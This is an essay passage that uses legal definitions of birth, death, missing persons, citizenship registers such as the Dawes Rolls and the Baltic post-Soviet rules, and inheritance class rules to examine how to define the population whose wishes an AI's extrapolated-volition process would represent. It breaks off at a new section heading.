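Birth is a clearer line than viability or conception, but it still needs a definition. Romanis (2019), in *Challenging the ‘Born Alive’ Threshold*, shows how surgery has begun to blur the line. In 2016, surgeons in Texas took Lynlee Boemer almost entirely out of her mother's womb to remove a tumour. She was outside for about 20 minutes, still attached by the umbilical cord, before they put her back to finish growing. If birth means leaving the mother's body, as the English cases suggest, Lynlee was born during the operation and then became unborn again. Romanis objects to calling her a person for those 20 minutes, because surgeons might then claim authority to go beyond what her mother had consented to.

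Artificial wombs raise the opposite problem. In 2017, researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for four weeks in fluid-filled bags that imitated a womb. A human fetus moved from its mother to such a bag would keep functioning and developing as a fetus does in the womb, but English law would probably count it as born.

The test for "alive" varies too. In *R v Iby*, an Australian case that Savell discusses, a man driving a stolen car too fast hit a woman who was 38 weeks pregnant. Doctors delivered her son by caesarean section and put him on a ventilator, but he died about two hours later. The defence argued that he had never been alive, because there was little evidence that he had breathed unaided. The court held that any sign of life after delivery was enough, and that his heartbeat met this test. Some earlier judges had looked for breathing or an independent circulation. Richards,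 Madden and Cockburn's *Considering the "born-alive" rule and possession of sperm following death* describes a similar dispute in South Australia. It determined whether a coroner could hold an inquest, since without a live birth there was no "death of a person" to investigate.

Statisticians face the same question. The World Health Organization (WHO) counts a birth as live if the newborn breathes or shows any other sign of life, such as a heartbeat, a pulsing umbilical cord or a definite movement of voluntary muscle. The length of the pregnancy doesn't matter. The Soviet Union recognised only breathing as a sign of life. It also left babies born before 28 weeks, or weighing less than 1,000 grams, out of its records of both births and deaths unless they survived for seven days.

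That rule made infant mortality look lower than it was. Suppose a region records 1,000 live births and 15 infant deaths, but leaves out six very small babies who died within a week of birth. The Soviet method gives 15 deaths per 1,000 births. The WHO method counts 21 deaths among 1,006 births, or nearly 21 per 1,000. When Kazakhstan adopted the WHO definition in 2008, its official rate rose from under 15 to almost 21 per 1,000 in one year. Russia began registering all live-born babies of 500 grams or more in 2012, and its rate rose from 7.4 to 8.6. The change in counting is a much more likely explanation for each increase than a sudden decline in medical care.

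Rich countries also differ in which very premature babies they register. The United States records any newborn that shows a sign of life, whereas several European countries have used a minimum weight or length of pregnancy. The US National Center for Health Statistics calculated that excluding births before 24 weeks lowered America's 2010 infant mortality rate from 6.1 to 4.2 deaths per 1,000 live births. That was still about double the rates in Finland, Sweden and Denmark calculated the same way, so differences in registration explain only part of America's poor ranking.

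### Spain's test of human form

For more than a century, under Article 30 of its Civil Code of 1889, Spain counted a newborn as born for civil purposes only if it had "human form" and lived for 24 hours entirely separate from its mother.

The test of form came from Roman law. Paulus wrote that offspring with a shape contrary to humankind's did not count as children, but a baby with extra limbs did. The *Siete Partidas*, a thirteenth-century Castilian code, kept the distinction and excluded babies with the head or limbs of a beast. These rules made some sense to people who believed that a woman could give birth to an animal. Since no woman can, the test could only have excluded human babies with severe deformities.

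The 24-hour requirement came from the Laws of Toro of 1505 and served a practical purpose in inheritance disputes. If a father died before his child was born and the baby then lived for only an hour, the father's property could pass to the baby and from the baby to the mother's family. Requiring the baby to survive a full day made such transfers less common. But the rule also applied to parents who had no estate. If their baby died after 20 hours, the civil registry filed the death with the miscarriages and did not record that a person had lived.

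Article 30 applied only to civil matters, so it never determined whether killing a newborn was a crime. The article fitted badly with the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires states to register children immediately after birth and gives each child a right to a name from birth. In 2011, a law reforming Spain's civil registry replaced both tests. A child in Spain now becomes a person at live birth, once it has completely left its mother's body.

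The test of form shows the risk of defining humans by their properties. Lawmakers used body shape as a sign of being human, and once the reason for the test had gone, it could only exclude people they had no reason to exclude. A specification that identified humans by their anatomy or by a reference genome could also wrongly exclude people with unusual bodies or genes.

### One child or two

In August 2000, a hospital in Manchester delivered conjoined twins, whom the English courts called Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, and she survived on blood that Jodie's heart pumped through a shared artery. Doctors expected the strain to kill both girls within months. Surgery to separate them would probably save Jodie but kill Mary within minutes. Their parents refused consent on religious grounds, and the hospital asked the courts for permission to operate.

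In *Re A*, reported in 2001, the Court of Appeal first had to decide whether the conjoined twins Jodie and Mary were one person or two. Mary had never breathed for herself and couldn't live apart from her sister. If she had not been a person, surgeons could have treated her as tissue attached to Jodie. Lord Justice Ward held that both girls were alive and that each was a separate person. Mary had left her mother's body, and depending on her sister did not stop her from being a person. Each twin also had her own brain, and the doctors regarded them as two patients.

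Because Mary was a person, the judges had to justify an operation that would kill her. They allowed it, but for different reasons. Ward compared the operation to defending Jodie against a fatal threat, while Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, the principle that an otherwise criminal act may be lawful if it prevents a greater evil. When surgeons separated the twins in November 2000, Mary died and Jodie survived.

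The decision shows that one delivery can produce two persons who share a body and a blood supply. But the twins had separate brains, which made the count fairly easy. The court did not have to decide how many persons to count if two minds had shared parts of one brain, or if a single mind had split after birth.

### Applying a birth test to an extrapolation base

A birth test would settle some of the cases on Bostrom's list. It would exclude embryos, fetuses and everyone not yet conceived, and it would include infants and severely demented patients without measuring their abilities. It would also count a split-brain patient once, because one person was born, long before the surgery, but it wouldn't settle whether the two halves now have separate wishes.

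Many people would be close to the line. About 130 million babies are born each year, or roughly 250 a minute, so some deliveries would be under way at whatever moment a designer chose. Around 100 million fetuses, equal to more than 1% of humanity, would be born alive over the following nine months. This weakens Bostrom's suggestion that the marginal cases are too few to matter much, although the adults-only base he proposes would also exclude newborns.

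A birth test needs the word "human" to exclude other animals, since elephants are born too. The test has no clear meaning for digital minds. A designer could treat a program's first run as its birth, but that would not limit copying, whereas every new human member requires a pregnancy.

A birth test also has no means of removing anyone. Brain-dead patients were born alive, and so was nearly everyone in a cemetery.

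## Death and disappearance as the point of exit

Under the old common law, a person was legally dead when all their vital functions had stopped, which doctors recognised by the absence of breathing and a heartbeat. The brain failed within minutes of the heart and lungs, so nobody needed to decide which organ mattered. In the twentieth century, mechanical ventilators separated these failures. A ventilator can supply oxygen to a patient whose brain has stopped working. The heart can then go on beating, because it doesn't need the brain to set its rhythm, so the patient is still alive by the old test.

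### Two tests of death

In 1968, a Harvard committee described the signs of a permanently non-functioning brain: no response to stimuli, no unaided breathing, and no brain stem reflexes. The neurologist Ariane Lewis writes in *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer* (Scientific American) that the committee expected doctors to adopt its criteria without any change in the law. But Kansas passed the first statute in 1970, and within ten years about 25 states had statutes based on several competing models.

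The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws proposed the *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980) as a single text for the states to adopt. Under the Act, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly stopped. The Act leaves the choice of medical tests to "accepted medical standards". Pope reports in *Brain Death Statutes* that 40 of 56 American jurisdictions have adopted it and that the other 16 have similar rules.

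Under the drafters' notes, patients in a persistent vegetative state do not meet the second test, for brain death, because only part of the brain has failed. So among the doubtful cases Bostrom lists, vegetative and severely demented patients are legally alive, and brain-dead patients are legally dead. The brain test decides less than half of one percent of American deaths, according to Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024) in *By Statute or by Common Law?*

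### Why the revision stalled

The usual bedside examination doesn't measure everything the Act requires. Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty (2025), in *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, point out that it omits the hypothalamus, a small brain region that helps regulate hormones and water balance. Estimates of the share of patients who keep some hypothalamic function after a diagnosis of brain death range from 9% to 90%. Those patients are not dead under the wording of the Act, but the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines allow doctors to declare them dead.

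In 2023, the Academy also replaced "irreversible" with "permanent", which means that the function has gone and doctors will not try to restore it. If a patient has refused resuscitation and her heart stops, it has stopped permanently but perhaps not irreversibly, because a doctor might have been able to restart it.

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the 1980 model statute under an earlier name, appointed a committee to reconcile the law with the medicine. One draft would have written the Academy's guidelines into the statute. Some critics wanted to keep the statute and improve the tests, while others wanted to abandon the concept of brain death. The commission suspended the work in autumn 2023, and Fitzsimmons and colleagues describe the pause as indefinite.

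Thumma and colleagues, who led the committee, wrote that a widely accepted definition needed more time and public discussion. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on a history of the Act published in late 2025, gives a reason for the disagreement that more time may not remove. The drafters of 1980 believed that the body would soon die without the brain, because the brain keeps it working as a whole. The commissioners learned that a body can survive for years after the diagnosis, and they could not agree on what this implied. Without the drafters' premise, someone has to argue that the loss of consciousness and unaided breathing is enough to end a person's legal life, and examining the patient cannot settle that question.

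The circulatory test also faces difficulties. Surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead. Stein (2026), in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, reports that bioethicists have doubts about new guidelines for a retrieval procedure that keeps blood flowing through the organs. In one form of the procedure, a doctor declares death because circulation has stopped, and surgeons then use a pump to restart it in part of the body. Restarting the flow is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the loss of circulation be "irreversible".

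### Dead in California, alive in New Jersey

In December 2013, 13-year-old Jahi McMath had throat surgery for sleep apnoea at a children's hospital in Oakland, California. She bled heavily afterwards and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it, but her brain had gone without oxygen, and on 12 December they declared her brain-dead. *Re A (A Child) and the United Kingdom Code of Practice* reports that her parents argued that as Christians they believed she was alive while her heart was beating. A judge asked for an outside opinion, and ruled that she was dead after a Stanford neurologist confirmed the diagnosis with a second examination and a test of blood flow to the brain.

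*Lessons from the Case of Jahi McMath* (Truog, 2018) reports that the hospital then agreed to release McMath to her mother with the ventilator still running. The coroner issued a death certificate, and two days later she was taken to New Jersey. The *New Jersey Declaration of Death Act* forbids doctors to use the brain test if they have reason to believe that it would violate the patient's personal religious beliefs. Only the circulatory test then applies, and insurers may not refuse cover because of those beliefs. The Act, passed in 1991, accommodates traditions such as most forms of Haredi Judaism (Son and Setta, *Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases*, 2018).

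McMath spent most of the next four years in an apartment in New Jersey, where she grew and went through puberty. She died after abdominal complications in June 2018, and New Jersey issued a second death certificate. For four and a half years, she had been legally dead in California and legally alive in New Jersey. Whether an extrapolation base of "everyone legally alive" included her would have depended on which state's law the designer meant. Even within New Jersey, two patients with identical injuries can differ in legal status because their families report different religious beliefs.

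She may also have recovered slightly. *The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021), which draws on her medical records, eyewitnesses and home videos, concludes that she sometimes responded to commands, and that the original diagnosis was wrong even though her doctors had followed the guidelines. Videos are weaker evidence than a formal examination. But the long record of brain-dead patients who never improved is also weaker evidence than it looks, because hospitals nearly always withdraw support soon after the diagnosis, as Truog points out. He suggests that brain injury is a continuum on which the law has drawn a sharp line, and that McMath may have started just below the line and risen above it. He would keep the line anyway, as he would keep 18 as the age of majority. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a patient wrongly declared dead will usually be taken off support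 and can't wait for the mistake to be corrected, as a 17-year-old can.

In a 2026 Texas case, the parents of two-year-old Annelise Camp sued to stop the hospital from examining her for brain death after she nearly drowned in a hotel pool. KTBB's *Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny brain* (2026) reports that a court granted a temporary injunction, and that no Texas court appeared to have ruled on the question before. ABC News' *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute* (2026) reports that the family moved her to Louisiana, where she died in August after doctors removed her breathing tubes. While the injunction lasted, she remained legally alive in Texas whatever the condition of her brain. A rule that requires an official finding before a member exits therefore lets anyone who can block the finding keep that member in.

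### Presumed death

If someone disappears, there is no body to examine, so the law relies on the passage of time. In seventeenth-century England, many leases lasted as long as a named person lived. If that person went overseas and sent no news, the landlord could not prove that the lease had ended. The Cestui Que Vie Act of 1666 required courts to treat the person as dead after seven years without proof of life. If the person turned out to be alive, the evicted tenant could take back the land and recover the lost profits with interest.

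The common law came to presume death, usually after seven years, if people who would expect to hear from the missing person had heard nothing. Courts can act sooner if the evidence points to a death, as after a shipwreck. In England and Wales, the Presumption of Death Act 2013 lets the High Court issue a declaration that ends the missing person's marriage and allows heirs to inherit. If the person comes back, the court can revoke the declaration, but the marriage stays ended, and the court will normally redistribute property only if someone applies within five years.

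Some places make a declaration of death harder to reverse. Donald Miller left his home in Ohio in 1986, and a court declared him dead in 1994. In 2013 he appeared in court and asked to be made legally alive again, but the judge refused because Ohio allowed only three years to change such a ruling. His former wife had opposed the request, fearing that she would have to repay the Social Security benefits their children had received after his supposed death.

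Time limits protect people who have remarried, inherited or spent money in the belief that someone was dead. Protecting them is a good reason to leave property where it is, but a poor reason to deny that a man is alive. In an extrapolation base, nobody inherits a missing member's share, so there would be less reliance to protect. Wrongly keeping one dead person among eight billion members would also hardly change the result, while wrongly removing a living person takes away their whole say. This difference favours keeping missing people in until there is evidence that they have died.

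### Living people in death registers

Most officials check a person's status in a register without seeing the person, so a false record of death can have many of the effects of a real death. In the 1970s Lal Bihari, a farmer from Azamgarh in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, applied for a loan and learned that he was officially dead. Relatives had bribed an official to record his death so that they could take his land. He spent years trying to create official evidence that he was alive, including by standing for parliament against Rajiv Gandhi, and he founded an Association of the Dead for people in the same position. Officials corrected his record in 1994. The association later claimed about 20,000 members across India, but the figure is hard to check because corrupt officials have no reason to count these cases.

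Honest mistakes are common too. The US Social Security Administration collects more than three million death reports a year, and banks and other agencies use its death file to detect fraud. In March 2025, the agency said that less than one-third of 1% of these reports wrongly named a living person. That could still be up to about 10,000 people a year, who may lose their benefits or access to their bank accounts until they prove they are alive. Missing death records are far more numerous. In 2023, the agency's inspector general found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death, almost none of whom were receiving payments.

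In April 2025, The New York Times and other outlets reported that officials had deliberately entered more than 6,000 living immigrants in the death file. Most had held temporary permission to stay in the United States until the Trump administration revoked it. The purpose was to cut them off from legal work and banking so that they would leave. The White House alleged that they had criminal records or links to terrorism. According to press reports soon afterwards, some of them went to Social Security offices with identity documents and had their entries reversed. This remedy required them to appear in person before the government that was trying to remove them, which many would have had good reason to avoid.

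The officials needed only write access to a database; no legislature had changed the definition of death or taken away anyone's personhood. A designer who defines the base using a register would have to protect the register from its keepers as well as from the AI, and would need a way to find wrongly listed people who cannot come forward.

### Cryonics patients

Cryonics companies, which freeze people in the hope of later revival, have several hundred patients. These patients must be legally dead before they are frozen, since freezing a living person would be homicide. In 2016, a 14-year-old girl with terminal cancer wanted her body to be frozen, and an English judge let her mother arrange it. He was deciding which parent would control her remains and took no position on whether cryonics works.

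Arbital would include "retrievable" cryonics patients but leave out the rest of the dead, partly because someone like the physicist Leo Szilard will not come back to complain, and the living can still choose to include him if their extrapolated wishes favour it. The first reason fails for anyone who might come back. Lal Bihari and Donald Miller did complain, and a revived cryonics patient could too.

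It is hard to know who is retrievable. Nobody has revived a frozen human being, and whether anyone can may depend on how much of the brain's structure survives freezing. If revival becomes possible, some declarations of death will turn out to have been false under the 1980 Act's wording, because the loss of function was never irreversible. Part of the case for including the powerless was that they will live in the future the AI creates. For frozen patients this argument is circular, because they will live in that future only if someone chooses to revive them, and that choice may fall to the AI acting on the wishes of a base that excludes them.

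The legal tests are also a poor guide for CEV. Hypothalamic function matters under the Act, but an AI can't learn from it what a patient would want. CEV starts from a model of a mind, so the relevant test is whether enough of the brain's structure remains to build one. A well-preserved cryonics patient might pass even when a patient whose heart is still beating would not. But excluding legally living patients on this ground would be risky, because doctors have documented patients who regained some consciousness after being diagnosed as permanently vegetative.

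### A reversible exit rule

The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to organ donation safety*, which the governor signed in April 2026, shows how to make an exit rule easier to reverse. Anyone present during organ recovery can stop all work by reporting a possible sign of life, such as an attempt to breathe, or a doubt about the declaration of death. Work may not resume until the hospital's own clinical team has reassessed the patient. Nobody may punish the person who made the report, and the hospital must record its reasons and findings.

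An extrapolation base could work similarly. A finding of death would suspend a member's place without erasing it, and anyone could challenge the finding on that member's behalf, which would help people who cannot appear in person. The AI would keep whatever information it needed to restore the member, with no deadline like Ohio's. Missing people would stay in by default. Cryonics patients could have reserved places, like those of children conceived before the cut-off, and each patient would take their place if the AI found that their mind was recoverable.

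Such a rule is only useful before the AI acts irreversibly. The Kentucky pause has to come before surgeons remove the organs, and restoring a member would achieve little if the AI had already used the first result to reshape the world. The AI would have to resolve challenges before acting, or take only reversible steps while any were open. Waiting for every cryonics patient could take decades, so a designer would probably need to let the AI begin with some places unresolved and revise its result later.

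## Fixing the starting population by a list or a date

Rules on birth and death change a population that already exists. Under a descent rule, a child is a member if a parent is, but tracing the rule back never leads to a first member. Lawmakers have to identify the first members in some other way. Ireland's 1956 Act started with people who were already citizens, and their citizenship went back to the constitution of 1922. That constitution gave citizenship to people living in the new state when it took effect, on 6 December 1922, if they had been born in Ireland, had a parent born there, or had lived in the state for seven years.

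Ireland's founders used a date to fix the starting population, while other governments have written a list of names and closed it. Both methods can serve as pointing definitions, but they fail in different ways.

### The Baltic states after Soviet rule

The Soviet Union annexed Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in 1940. When the three countries regained independence half a century later, each had many residents who had moved there from elsewhere in the Soviet Union, or whose parents had. The new governments had to decide whether these people were citizens.

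Lithuania offered citizenship to nearly all of them. A law of November 1989 gave permanent residents with no family link to the pre-war state two years to become citizens by signing a declaration of loyalty, and most did.

In October 1991, Latvia's parliament resolved that everyone who had been a citizen on 17 June 1940, the day Soviet troops occupied the country, was still a citizen, and so were their descendants. Estonia adopted a similar rule. Both countries argued that the occupation had been illegal, so the two states had never ceased to exist and already had citizens. Everyone else counted as an immigrant and might later apply for naturalization.

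The Lithuanian offer was also easier to make, because ethnic Lithuanians were about 80% of Lithuania's population in the 1989 Soviet census, while ethnic Latvians were only 52% of Latvia's. The Latvian rule didn't mention ethnicity, and a Russian whose grandparents had been citizens in 1940 qualified. But most of the people it excluded were Russian speakers, as its supporters knew they would be. Governments can choose a cut-off date because of whom it excludes, and authorities in Myanmar and the Indian state of Assam have also used dates to exclude people.

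People left without citizenship in Latvia made up almost 30% of the population in 1996, according to Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, or roughly 700,000 people. At the start of 2026 they made up 8.7%. BB.LV's *In Latvia, there are over 162 thousand non-citizens* (2026) gives the number as 162,682. The Office of Citizenship and Migration Affairs' *Statistics on naturalization* records 150,843 naturalizations between February 1995 and the end of 2025, which can explain little more than a quarter of the fall. Many of the others died, emigrated or took another country's citizenship. Children of two non-citizens have automatically become Latvian citizens at birth only since 2020, unless their parents choose another nationality.

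The choice of first members also determined who could later revise that choice. Only the restored citizens could vote in Latvia's 1993 election, and the parliament they elected wrote the rules on naturalization. In a 1998 referendum, about 53% of voters voted to keep amendments that made naturalization easier. Noncitizens had to wait for citizens to agree, much as women had to wait for existing voters in Baum's example of women's suffrage.

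"Everyone now alive" resembles Lithuania's choice, since it takes the population as it stands and does not ask how anyone came to be there.

### A closed list of names

The closest legal match to a pointing definition is the Dawes Rolls, a list of the citizens of five Native American nations in what is now Oklahoma: the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw, Creek and Seminole. Settlers wanted the land that each nation held in common, and Congress decided to divide it into individual plots, as the federal judge Thomas Hogan recounts in *Cherokee Nation v. Nash* (2017). Officials compiled the list to establish who was entitled to a plot. According to DocsTeach's *Dawes Rolls*, it recorded each person's name, sex and degree of Indian "blood", and those on it received an allotment of land.

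The Dawes Commission sorted applicants using three kinds of card. According to the National Archives' *Dawes Records*, "straight" cards were for approved applicants, "R" cards for rejected ones and "D" cards for doubtful ones. The commission eventually moved everyone on a "D" card to one of the other two groups.

Congress set 4 March 1907 as the closing date. When the House debated the bill in 1906, members asked Representative Charles Curtis why it fixed a date while claims were unresolved, and he kept answering that "we want to close those rolls". But the Chickasaw Nation's *The Dawes Rolls* notes that court cases over disputed enrolments lasted until 1914, and the genealogy company Ancestry reports that an act of that year added another 312 people.

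Today, people qualify for citizenship of the Cherokee Nation or the Muscogee (Creek) Nation by proving descent from someone on the rolls. An ancestor who was plainly Cherokee in 1900 but isn't on the rolls doesn't count. Some traditionalists refused to enrol because they opposed the division of the land, so their descendants may be unable to qualify. Officials made the rolls to distribute plots of land, but they now also determine who can vote in tribal elections.

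### The Freedmen rolls

Some citizens of the five nations had enslaved Black people, and the nations' governments allied with the Confederacy in the Civil War. In treaties of 1866, the Cherokee and the Creeks agreed to end slavery and to give the same rights as native citizens to former slaves and free Black residents, known as Freedmen, and to their descendants.

This starting population also depended on a date. Freedmen whom the war had driven out of the Cherokee Nation had six months to return. In 1885, the former Cherokee chief William Ross told a Senate committee that a great many others would have been citizens if they had come back in time.

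Officials kept recounting the Cherokee Freedmen. A federal census known as the Wallace Roll found 3,524 of them entitled to share in the proceeds of land sales. A court then ordered a new roll in 1896, and by early 1906 the Dawes Commission had its own list of 4,094. *The Dawes Roll* describes a 1900 convention at which Cherokee Freedmen, evidently expecting the result to depend on who did the counting, asked for the Wallace Roll to be the basis of their citizenship and for a say in choosing one of the commissioners.

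The commission enrolled Freedmen separately from citizens "by blood". Two descendants of Creek Freedmen, Rhonda Grayson and Jeffrey Kennedy, allege in a federal *Complaint* (2026) that its staff sorted people by appearance and put anyone with known African ancestry on the Freedmen roll. The complaint quotes the historian Kent Carter, who found that the staff always enrolled Creek applicants as Freedmen if one parent was a Freedman and the other an Indian. Under that practice, the staff would have listed a woman in 1900 with a Creek father and a formerly enslaved mother as a Freedwoman and recorded no degree of Creek blood. Her great-grandchildren could not use the rolls to prove their Creek ancestry.

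The sorting did much more damage once the nations used it to decide who was a citizen. In 1977, the Creek chief Claud Cox told his council that three Freedmen bands could outnumber other citizens, and he wanted a new constitution that would "keep the Creek Indian in Control". The constitution adopted in 1979 limited citizenship to people on the "by blood" roll and their descendants. It passed by 1,896 votes to 1,694, and the complaint alleges that Freedmen were not allowed to vote. In 2007, Cherokee voters approved a similar amendment, which affected 2,869 Freedmen citizens.

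### How the courts ruled

The Cherokee Nation argued in *Nash* that its own constitution had made the Freedmen citizens, so its voters could amend it to remove them. It also argued that a 1906 act of Congress had narrowed the treaty's promise to people who had lived in the nation by February 1867, all of whom were dead. Hogan replied that the relevant part of the act governed only roughly the last ten months of enrolment. Officials had also enrolled many Freedmen born after 1867, so they can't have read the promise that narrowly. He ruled that the treaty still guaranteed citizenship to the descendants of people on the Freedmen roll. WGBH's *Judge Rules That Cherokee Freedmen Have Right To Tribal Citizenship* (2017) quotes his ruling that the nation could go on defining itself but had to do so "equally and evenhandedly".

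The Cherokee Nation accepted the decision. In 2021 its own Supreme Court, in *In re Cherokee Nation*, declared that Freedmen have rights equal to those of Cherokees "by blood" and struck that phrase from the Nation's constitution.

The Creek case has gone less smoothly. In 2019 the nation's Citizenship Board rejected Grayson and Kennedy, who descend from people on the Freedmen roll. The board's lawyers argued that the nation was free to change its rules because the 1866 treaty lacked any word such as "forever". The nation's Supreme Court held in *Citizenship Board of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation v. Grayson* (2025) that the treaty covered descendants and set no point at which they stopped qualifying. It voided the words "by blood" throughout the nation's citizenship law and read the rest as covering descendants of anyone on either roll. This made the rolls' racial sorting irrelevant to citizenship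 without correcting any entries, which is more practical than re-examining the ancestry of thousands of dead people.

A month later, the nation's principal chief, David Hill, told the board to keep accepting Freedmen's applications but not to process them until the tribal council had reviewed the law, Newsday reported. Lawyers for Grayson and Kennedy asked the court three times to hold the nation in contempt, according to NonDoc. The court refused and closed the case in its *Order Denying Respondents' Motions for Contempt* (2026). It found that the government had taken some steps to comply, though more slowly than the judges would have liked, and left the timing and the necessary legislation to the elected branches. Grayson and Kennedy still had no citizenship cards when they sued in federal court that July, as ABC News' *Black members of Oklahoma Native American tribe file federal lawsuit*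 (2026) reports. Hill has asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that only a constitutional amendment and legislation can make Freedmen citizens (Law360's *Muscogee Chief Says Court Can't Grant Freedmen Citizenship*).

About 6,777 people were on the Creek Freedmen roll. The complaint cites a federal estimate that between 43,500 and 117,300 of their descendants are alive, or roughly 6 to 17 for every name. Because membership passes by descent, each clerk's decision about a person also affects that person's descendants, and it affects more people in each generation.

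### Blood quantum

The Cherokee and Muscogee nations require no minimum share of tribal ancestry. Many other tribes require a minimum share, which they call blood quantum. A child's quantum is the average of the two parents'. If a woman has a quantum of 1, and she and her descendants all have children with people who have no tribal ancestry, her child's quantum is 1/2, her grandchild's is 1/4 and her great-grandchild's is 1/8. The Navajo Nation requires at least 1/4, so the great-grandchild would not qualify there but would under a rule that required only descent.

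The two kinds of rule produce populations of very different sizes. The Cherokee Nation has grown from about 40,000 listed people to more than 450,000 citizens. Under a blood-quantum rule, a tribe whose members often marry outsiders will eventually shrink, however many children they have. Supporters of blood quantum value the closer ties among members and the limit on how many people share the tribe's resources, while critics object that it treats a political community as a race.

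Blood quantum still requires a list, because someone has to record the first fractions. It also makes the list's errors more harmful. If a clerk wrote 1/2 for the woman in the example, her grandchild's quantum would be 1/8 instead of 1/4, which is too low for membership, while 1/4 would have been enough.

### When a class of heirs closes

Inheritance lawyers face the same problem on a smaller scale when a will leaves money to a group, such as "my grandchildren", without naming its members. More grandchildren may be born after the will takes effect, and the executors can't work out anyone's share until they know how many people will share the money. Under a traditional English rule, the group closes when its first member becomes entitled to a share, and only people born or conceived by then can be included.

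Suppose Margaret dies on 1 March 2010 and leaves £120,000 to "my grandchildren who reach 21". She has two grandchildren, Alice, born on 1 June 1995, and Ben, born in 2004. A third, Chloe, is born in 2014. When Alice turns 21 on 1 June 2016, the class closes with three members, and the executors pay her £40,000. Daniel, born in 2018, gets nothing because nobody can join the class after it closes. Members can still drop out. If Ben dies at 19, his share is split between the other two, so Alice gets another £20,000 and Chloe will get £60,000 if she reaches 21 in 2035.

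The rule is hard on Daniel, but without it Alice would have to wait until all of Margaret's children were dead, which is why lawyers call it the rule of convenience. A designer could similarly close an extrapolation base when the AI first has to combine people's wishes, which would be easier to defend than an arbitrary date.

### Lives in being and the fertile octogenarian

A second rule, the traditional rule against perpetuities, prevents the dead from controlling property for too long. A gift is valid only if it is certain from the start that any right to it will take effect within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the will took effect. The people alive at that moment, called "lives in being", form a closed class that can only shrink, so the period must eventually end.

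In *Re Moore* (1901), an English judge considered a class almost identical to "everyone now alive". A woman had left money to maintain a tomb until 21 years after the death of the last survivor of all persons living when she died. The judge held the gift void for uncertainty because nobody could ever establish when that last survivor had died. In *Re Villar*, reported in 1929, the Court of Appeal accepted a will that used the living descendants of Queen Victoria instead. There were about 120 of them, and tracing them all would be difficult but possible. The meaning of "all persons living" was clear in *Re Moore*, but nobody could prove when the last of them had died. An AI would face a similar problem of proof whenever it had to establish who had been alive at the cut-off.

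The best-known absurd result in this area comes from *Jee v Audley* (1787). Edward Audley left £1,000 to his niece and her descendants. If her line ever died out, the money was to go to the daughters then living of John and Elizabeth Jee, an elderly couple who had four daughters. Those four were lives in being, so a gift to them alone would have been valid. But the court assumed that the Jees could still have a fifth daughter, who would not be a life in being. The niece's line might die out long after everyone alive at Audley's death had died, so this hypothetical daughter might inherit too late. The court therefore held the gift to the Jees' daughters invalid, even for the four already born.

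In 1938 the American law professor W. Barton Leach named this imaginary mother the "fertile octogenarian". England's parliament addressed the problem in 1964 by letting courts presume that a woman over 55 cannot have a child. The judges' mistake had been to require certainty that a merely conceivable event would not happen. An AI could get stuck in the same way if it had to rule out every possible addition to its base before starting.

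The old assumption has since become less absurd. In 2019 an Indian woman, reported to be 73, gave birth to twins after IVF.

### Children conceived after a parent's death

Frozen sperm and embryos have also undermined the assumption that a man's children are all born no later than about nine months after his death. Robert Capato stored sperm before starting cancer treatment and died in Florida in March 2002. His widow, Karen, conceived by IVF the following January and gave birth to twins 18 months after his death. She applied for Social Security survivors benefits for the twins.

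In *Astrue v. Capato* (2012), the US Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the government that the twins qualified only if they could have inherited from their father under state law without a will. Under Florida law they could not, because he had died before they were conceived. Nobody disputed that they were his biological children. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that Congress had designed the benefits mainly for families who lose a worker's support, and had reasonably used state inheritance law to identify those families.

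The result depended on where Robert Capato had lived, which was Florida. In California, a child conceived after a parent's death can inherit if the parent consented in writing and the pregnancy began within two years. The Roman fiction that treats an unborn child as already born would not have helped the Capato twins, who had not been conceived when their father died. A designer who reserves places for children conceived before a cut-off would leave out children like them, even if their parents had frozen sperm or eggs years earlier.

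### What a list does better, and how it fails

A list avoids mistakes like those of Spain's "human form" test, because a baby whose name is already on the register counts regardless of its appearance. A closed list would also exclude copies of a digital mind, however many someone made.

The drawback is that the list's compilers can decide a person's status by mistake or out of prejudice, and a descent rule then passes their decision on to the person's descendants. People who hide from officials or live beyond their reach don't get listed. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity, so a base built from existing registers would probably leave out many of the powerless people who, according to Arbital, should be included.

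A date avoids much of this, because membership then depends on a past fact, and a register is only evidence of that fact. A Latvian family that had lost its passports could use other documents to show that a grandfather had been a citizen in June 1940. A Creek family whose ancestor never enrolled cannot qualify through him, however much it can prove about him, because the Dawes system requires the entry itself.

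It is therefore safer to define an extrapolation base as "every human being alive at noon on a given day" than as "everyone on this register", as long as the AI treats registers as evidence and corrects them when it finds better evidence. The AI would also have less reason to tamper with registers, because deleting a name cannot change who was alive at noon.

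## Citizenship by place of birth and by descent

Most people become citizens at birth, without applying. Under jus soli ("right of the soil"), children born on a state's territory become its citizens. Under jus sanguinis ("right of blood"), children of a state's citizens become citizens too, wherever they are born. Many states combine elements of both.

To apply jus soli, an official needs to know where the child was born and whether an exception applies, such as the one for children of foreign diplomats. The birth certificate usually settles both. To apply jus sanguinis, the official needs to know who the child's legal parents are and whether either was a citizen when the child was born. If the parent's citizenship also came by descent, the official has to ask the same questions about a grandparent, and so on back to an ancestor who became a citizen in another way.

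Citizenship by descent is harder to prove the further back the claim goes, because it depends on more records. If each birth record had a 95% chance of having survived without errors, a claim based on place of birth, which needs one record, would succeed 95% of the time. A claim through a great-grandparent needs four, and if the losses are independent, all four would be in order only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). A foundling's citizenship also can't be determined by descent, which is why the Irish presumption about deserted newborns is necessary.

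### From Calvin's Case to Wong Kim Ark

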